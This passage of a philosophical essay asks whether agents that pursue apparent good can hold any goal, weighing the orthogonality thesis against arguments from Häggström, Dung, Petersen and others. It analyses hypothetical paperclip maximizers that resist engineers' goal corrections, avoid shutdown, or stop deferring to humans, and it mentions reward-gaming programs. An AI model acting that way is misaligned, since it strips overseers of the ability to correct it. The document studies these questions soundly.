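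## Whether an agent that aims at apparent good could have any goal whatever

We might find it reassuring if an experiment like this one showed that the coding agent keeps working because passing the tests seems good to it. Things can seem good when they aren't, but more intelligent agents are usually better at discovering their mistakes, so a very intelligent agent might give up any goal that wasn't worth pursuing. That would conflict with the orthogonality thesis, according to which an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal.

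### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the axes of a graph on which each point stands for a possible agent. One agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another only about calculating the digits of pi. His best-known example is the paperclip maximizer, usually described as a superintelligence (a system far more intelligent than any human) that turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips.

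By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Derek Parfit describes a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom borrows the example but doesn't take sides on whether the man is irrational, because he could still be a brilliant planner. Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the thesis, such as an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long. He claims that the combinations are possible, but not that they would be easy to build.

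If Hume was right that only desire moves us, an agent could learn everything about goodness and keep its old goals. Bostrom welcomes this support, but he argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on it, for three reasons:

- Even if beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them.
- An agent might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
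- Engineers might be able to build a system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire, and still make it pursue any given goal.

A defender of the guise of the good can accept all three. If an agent has an overriding desire for paperclips, then paperclips seem good to it, and if a system has no desires, the thesis doesn't apply to it. The two theses conflict only if paperclips would stop seeming good to any sufficiently intelligent agent.

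Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online AI safety reference, describes what such a conflict would involve by comparing a superintelligence that wants paperclips for their own sake with one that makes them because aliens are paying it. If an agent could want paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they are, the paid agent could be far more intelligent than the one that wants them, and the orthogonality thesis would be false.

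### An argument from apparent good to good goals

We can set out the challenge as follows:

1. Anything that pursues a final goal sees some good in it.
2. There are truths about what is good, so a goal can seem good without being good.
3. The more intelligent an agent is, the better it is at discovering these truths.
4. An agent that discovers that its goal isn't good gives the goal up.
5. So a sufficiently intelligent agent pursues only goals that are really good.
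6. A goal that is really good isn't morally bad.
7. So a sufficiently intelligent agent has no morally bad goals.

Premise 1 goes further than most defenders of the guise of the good would. They apply their thesis to anything that desires things or acts intentionally, and some systems that pursue goals, such as a planner with a goal test, may do neither. The argument wouldn't apply to a powerful system of this kind, which could still turn people into paperclips. At most, then, the argument limits the goals of intentional agents.

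The argument also relies on two meanings of "good". According to the guise of the good, an agent has to see only *some* good in its goal. Paperclips hold sheets of paper together, so an agent that sees some good in them isn't mistaken, and it would still see that good if it were more intelligent. If it kills people to make more paperclips, its mistake is to think that paperclips are worth killing for. Likewise, a man who wants to ruin his enemy may be right that he will enjoy it. Premise 6 is therefore false of goals that are good only in some respect.

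We could repair the argument by requiring that whatever an agent pursues seems best to it overall. But this requirement is much stronger than the basic thesis, and it is hard to reconcile with the fact that people sometimes act against their own judgment.

### Whether there are truths about value to discover

Premises 2 to 4 resemble three views about morality that Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, combines. Moral realism holds that there are objective moral truths. He adds a form of cognitivism, on which any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and a form of internalism, on which any such agent that knows them acts on them. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, a paperclip maximizer that becomes intelligent enough will almost certainly drop its goal. (The guise of the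 good doesn't imply any of the three, since it isn't a claim about moral motivation.)

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which 65.35 per cent of the philosophers who specialize in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41.18 per cent towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. The real figure is probably lower if, as Dung thinks, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. The survey measured philosophers' opinions, not how likely the views are to be true. Häggström doubts the Tall Order but gives it some probability, so he thinks it lowers the risk from superintelligence without removing it.

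*Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that if moral truths are real in the same sense as mathematical ones, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt them whatever its designers want. The comparison with mathematics may not help much with premise 3. A mathematical mistake often leads to a contradiction, which an intelligent system can notice, but it is less clear that caring only about paperclips contradicts anything.

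### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, defend something like premise 3. They examine the standard argument that AI could lead to human extinction, which has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think the first premise concerns *general* intelligence, which is like ours but greater, while the second concerns *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow.

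Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. People sometimes reflect on their goals and revise them, so we would expect a machine with greater general intelligence to be able to do the same. That makes the orthogonality thesis doubtful. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might keep its goal, but it is hard to see how it would escape our control. A chess program deals only with its board. To consider seizing the electricity supply, it would have to reason about things outside the game, and Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't then also consider whether winning matters.

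Müller and Cannon give the example of an imaginary program that plays Go. People who fear AI suppose that the program could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to allow the first thought and rule out the second. Defenders of the risk argument could add that no goal is better than any other, or that a machine might know what is right and not be moved by it, but Müller and Cannon think either claim needs its own defence. They accept that a merely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

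Häggström replies that the risk argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He distinguishes being able to consider a thought from accepting it. A superintelligence could consider anything we can, including the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would lead it to reject that idea. A program for which "better" means "wins more games of Go" would also reject the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking one when the choice makes no difference to its games.

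This reply works for a program whose idea of "better" is only a label for its goal. But such a program fits only the trivial version of the guise of the good we found in Hobbes. On Tenenbaum's version, an agent that pursues winning because winning seems good can always ask whether winning really *is* good, even if it has no doubt that winning is its goal. Müller and Cannon are right about an agent of this kind, though it could ask the question and still get the answer wrong.

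### Knowing better and giving up the goal

Even if the agent finds the true answer, it may not change its goal. Dung points out that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, but not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might reason very well about ethics and know better than anyone what it ought to do, without caring about any of it.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a conversation about a superintelligent computer whose only aim is to cure cancer as quickly as possible. A language model was asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. Its answer is some evidence against assuming that future systems will understand morality badly. But by Dung's argument, it doesn't show what those systems will care about.

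For the sake of argument, Dung accepts a strong form of internalism, on which anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it. He then considers amoralists, who understand moral theory very well but are unmoved by it. Strong internalists can accept that such people could exist, but they deny that an amoralist who calls killing wrong is making a genuine moral judgment. They could say the same of a superintelligence that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. "This is not comforting", Dung remarks. A defender of the guise of the good could similarly say that the machine never really *wanted* paperclips, but that is no more comforting.

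Premise 4 also depends on what an appearance of good is. If it is a belief, as Raz thinks, then an agent that learns paperclips are worthless should stop seeing them as good. But if it is more like a visual illusion, paperclips could go on seeming good to a machine that knew they weren't, and the machine might go on making them. This second version of the thesis explains temptation best, but it also gives the weakest support to the argument for good goals.

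Häggström gives another reason to expect a paperclip maximizer to keep its goal. Suppose it considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard for comparing the two, and its standard is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal it has. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine couldn't use a more fundamental standard. Häggström answered that its goal would then never have been to maximize paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal.

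He admits that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed final goal. Tenenbaum could say that every agent is like the one Lindenfors had in mind, since it pursues its goal *as something good* and can find out that the goal isn't good. They disagree about whether an agent can judge its final goal by a standard that isn't just another goal.

Even if we grant premises 2 to 4, and take "good" to mean good overall, we might not be safe. Häggström recalls a possibility from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If pleasure were the only real good, a superintelligence that acted on this would have strong reasons to turn matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best material for that, so it would replace us.

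### Learning a final goal

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, proposes a standard for judging final goals that isn't itself a goal. He begins with how hard it is to say what a paperclip is. Do staples count? Does a clip 20 nanometres long count, though it is too small to hold ordinary paper? Is a clip still a paperclip if there is no paper left and nobody to use it? Programmers can't answer all such questions in advance, so the machine would have to learn the details of its goal.

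This looks impossible, because if the machine revises its goal for a reason, the reason seems to come from a deeper goal that it had all along, and if it revises its goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma". His solution is that the machine adjusts its plans, its beliefs and the details of its goal until they fit together. This coherence can guide reasoning but is too formal to count as a goal.

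Petersen then argues that this could make the machine ethical. A program can copy itself, so there may be no sharp line between its future self and a descendant with the same goal. Its designers directed it towards their goal in the same way that it directs its descendants towards its own. To work out what its goal is, it should therefore ask what its designers wanted paperclips for, and it will learn that they wanted useful ones. Even if the designer was a mad scientist taking revenge on a former boss, her goals are connected in the same way to other people's. The machine ends up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which he thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

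He gives about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He also makes an exception for goals simple enough to need no learning, such as making as many objects as possible of one exact alloy, shape and size. This is a large exception, since Bostrom thinks it would be easier to give an AI a simple goal than human values.

The step from the designers' goals to the machine's own is also doubtful, since a woman may know exactly what her parents wanted her to become and feel no reason to become it. Petersen mentions a further objection from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who describes a perfectly coherent Caligula whose aim is to cause as much suffering as possible. Petersen hopes that a machine's beliefs about copies and descendants will rule out such an aim, but Caligula could know everyone's goals and use that knowledge to plan his cruelties.

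### Possible goals and likely goals

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people misuse Bostrom's thesis. They defend the modest claim that intelligence and bad goals *can* go together, but then assume the two will be almost unrelated in practice, which the essay says exaggerates the danger of hostile AI.

Even the claim about possibility has a stronger and a weaker version, which Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. On the strong version, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in *every* environment, while on the weak version, each combination need only be possible in *some* environment. They reject the strong version because in some environments other agents could give a machine good reason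 to change its goal.

Critics in recent forum debates have also argued that competition would favour systems that value intelligence for its own sake, though they don't expect such systems to be kind to humans. They say a paperclip maximizer would have to keep relating everything it learned about physics to paperclips, while its rivals just got smarter. Defenders answer that the maximizer could seek intelligence as a means to making paperclips, and might need to beat its rivals only once.

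Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they learn human knowledge and human values from the same texts. A model asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production will discuss machinery and materials but never suggest using human flesh, since almost nothing in its training makes that a plausible continuation.

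Heylighen also thinks that values make intelligence possible. A chess game with about 30 moves available at each of 60 turns could go in 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, different ways, which is too many to examine. We cope with the real world by letting many values direct our attention to what matters. Heylighen argues that a machine with a single goal would have to work out how every possible step affected that goal, and could never finish.

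But AlphaZero has only one goal, and its learned evaluations let it play superb chess without examining every possible game. Heylighen can reply that chess is a very small world, but learned evaluations might serve a single goal in a larger world too. His point about training bears more on what models do by default than on what is possible. Gemma's preference for harmless tasks reversed when it was prompted to play an evil character, though its knowledge presumably stayed much the same.

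Dung sees some support for orthogonality in reinforcement learning, where engineers can train systems to excel at earning almost any reward, including pointless ones. Some game-playing programs, for example, go round in circles indefinitely because this scores points. Dung leaves open whether a system with the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need could also be trained to excel at earning almost any reward. The evidence about goals is also only indirect, because a system trained on a reward may not have that reward as its goal.

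### Machines that reason about ends

If intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, we could try to build machines that judge goals as well as pursue them. Wright and Sparks (2023) propose this in their conference paper *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*. They start from the work of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who thinks it is a mistake to give machines fixed objectives. Like King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, we are bad at saying exactly what we want. Russell wants machines to try to find out what we want without ever being certain that they know. They would then have a reason to ask us, and to let us switch them off.

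Wright and Sparks think Russell should have gone further. People sometimes want things that are pointless or wrong, and a machine that serves those wants efficiently isn't, in their view, really intelligent. They want machines to respond to reasons for having one end rather than another.

In *Human-centered AI*, Sparks and Wright (2023) apply a similar idea to how machines should understand humans. They imagine Ebenezer, who neglects everything else in his life for money. An assistant that uses the economists' model of choice will conclude that he prefers money and help him get it. An assistant that follows Aristotle will assume that he aims at what is good for him, which is the right amount of money in a good life. They also imagine Sherlock, who keeps taking a drug although he judges that he should stop. The economic assistant has to decide whether his behavior or his judgment shows his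 true preference, while the Aristotelian assistant goes by his judgment.

The Aristotelian assistant does well with Sherlock because Sherlock has a view about what is good for him and fails to act on it. Ebenezer is a harder case, because nothing suggests that a moderate amount of money seems good enough to *him*. Sparks and Wright admit that it is odd to credit him with an aim he plainly doesn't prefer. They suggest that he might have the final word on what he wants but not on whether the assistant should help him get it.

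Machines that judge ends for themselves might also be harder to control. Russell's machine asks us because it is trying to find out what *we* want. A machine uncertain about what is good would have reason to ask us only while it thought we could help it find out. If it came to trust its own judgment more than ours, it might stop asking, and we would have to hope it was right.

### Two paperclip maximizers

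Suppose two superintelligent machines make paperclips equally well. Paperclips seem good to one of them, the enthusiast. Nothing seems good to the other, the automaton, which just does whatever leads to more paperclips. If the guise of the good is true, only the enthusiast wants paperclips, but the automaton could still fill the world with them. Anscombe would add that the enthusiast must see some recognizable kind of good in paperclips, such as their usefulness or their neat shape.

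We could argue with the enthusiast. If it values paperclips because they are useful, we can point out that they are useless without paper and people. If it values their shape, we need a different argument, and it may have a good reply. It might also agree with us and keep making paperclips anyway, like someone who gives in to temptation. The automaton might defend paperclips just as fluently, but refuting its defence would not remove anything that keeps it making them. What we said could still affect its behaviour, for instance by giving it useful information about making paperclips.

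Either machine might accept a bargain to change its goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI that cares about ecosystems captures a paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the maximizer refuses, the captor will destroy it, along with every paperclip it finds. If the maximizer obeys, the captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximizer can work out that obeying leads to more paperclips without seeing any good in them, and it rewrites its goal.

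If engineers try to correct either machine by changing its goal, it has a reason to resist, because it will probably make more paperclips if it keeps its current goal. The enthusiast may also have a reason to cooperate. If it cares whether paperclips are *really* good, it should want to find out if they aren't. But if it is sure that they are, it will think the engineers are wrong.

Bostrom suggests that we can predict some of what an intelligent agent will do without knowing its final goal, because some means are useful for almost any goal. This works for both machines, since each needs metal and energy and has to avoid being switched off. They are harder to predict in unusual cases, such as Petersen's questions about staples and tiny clips. To predict the enthusiast, we would need to know what it likes about paperclips. If it likes their usefulness, it won't make clips 20 nanometres long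 and may also make staples, but if it likes their shape, it may make the tiny clips and ignore staples. To predict the automaton, we would need to know what its code or training treats as a paperclip, which might include a photograph of one.
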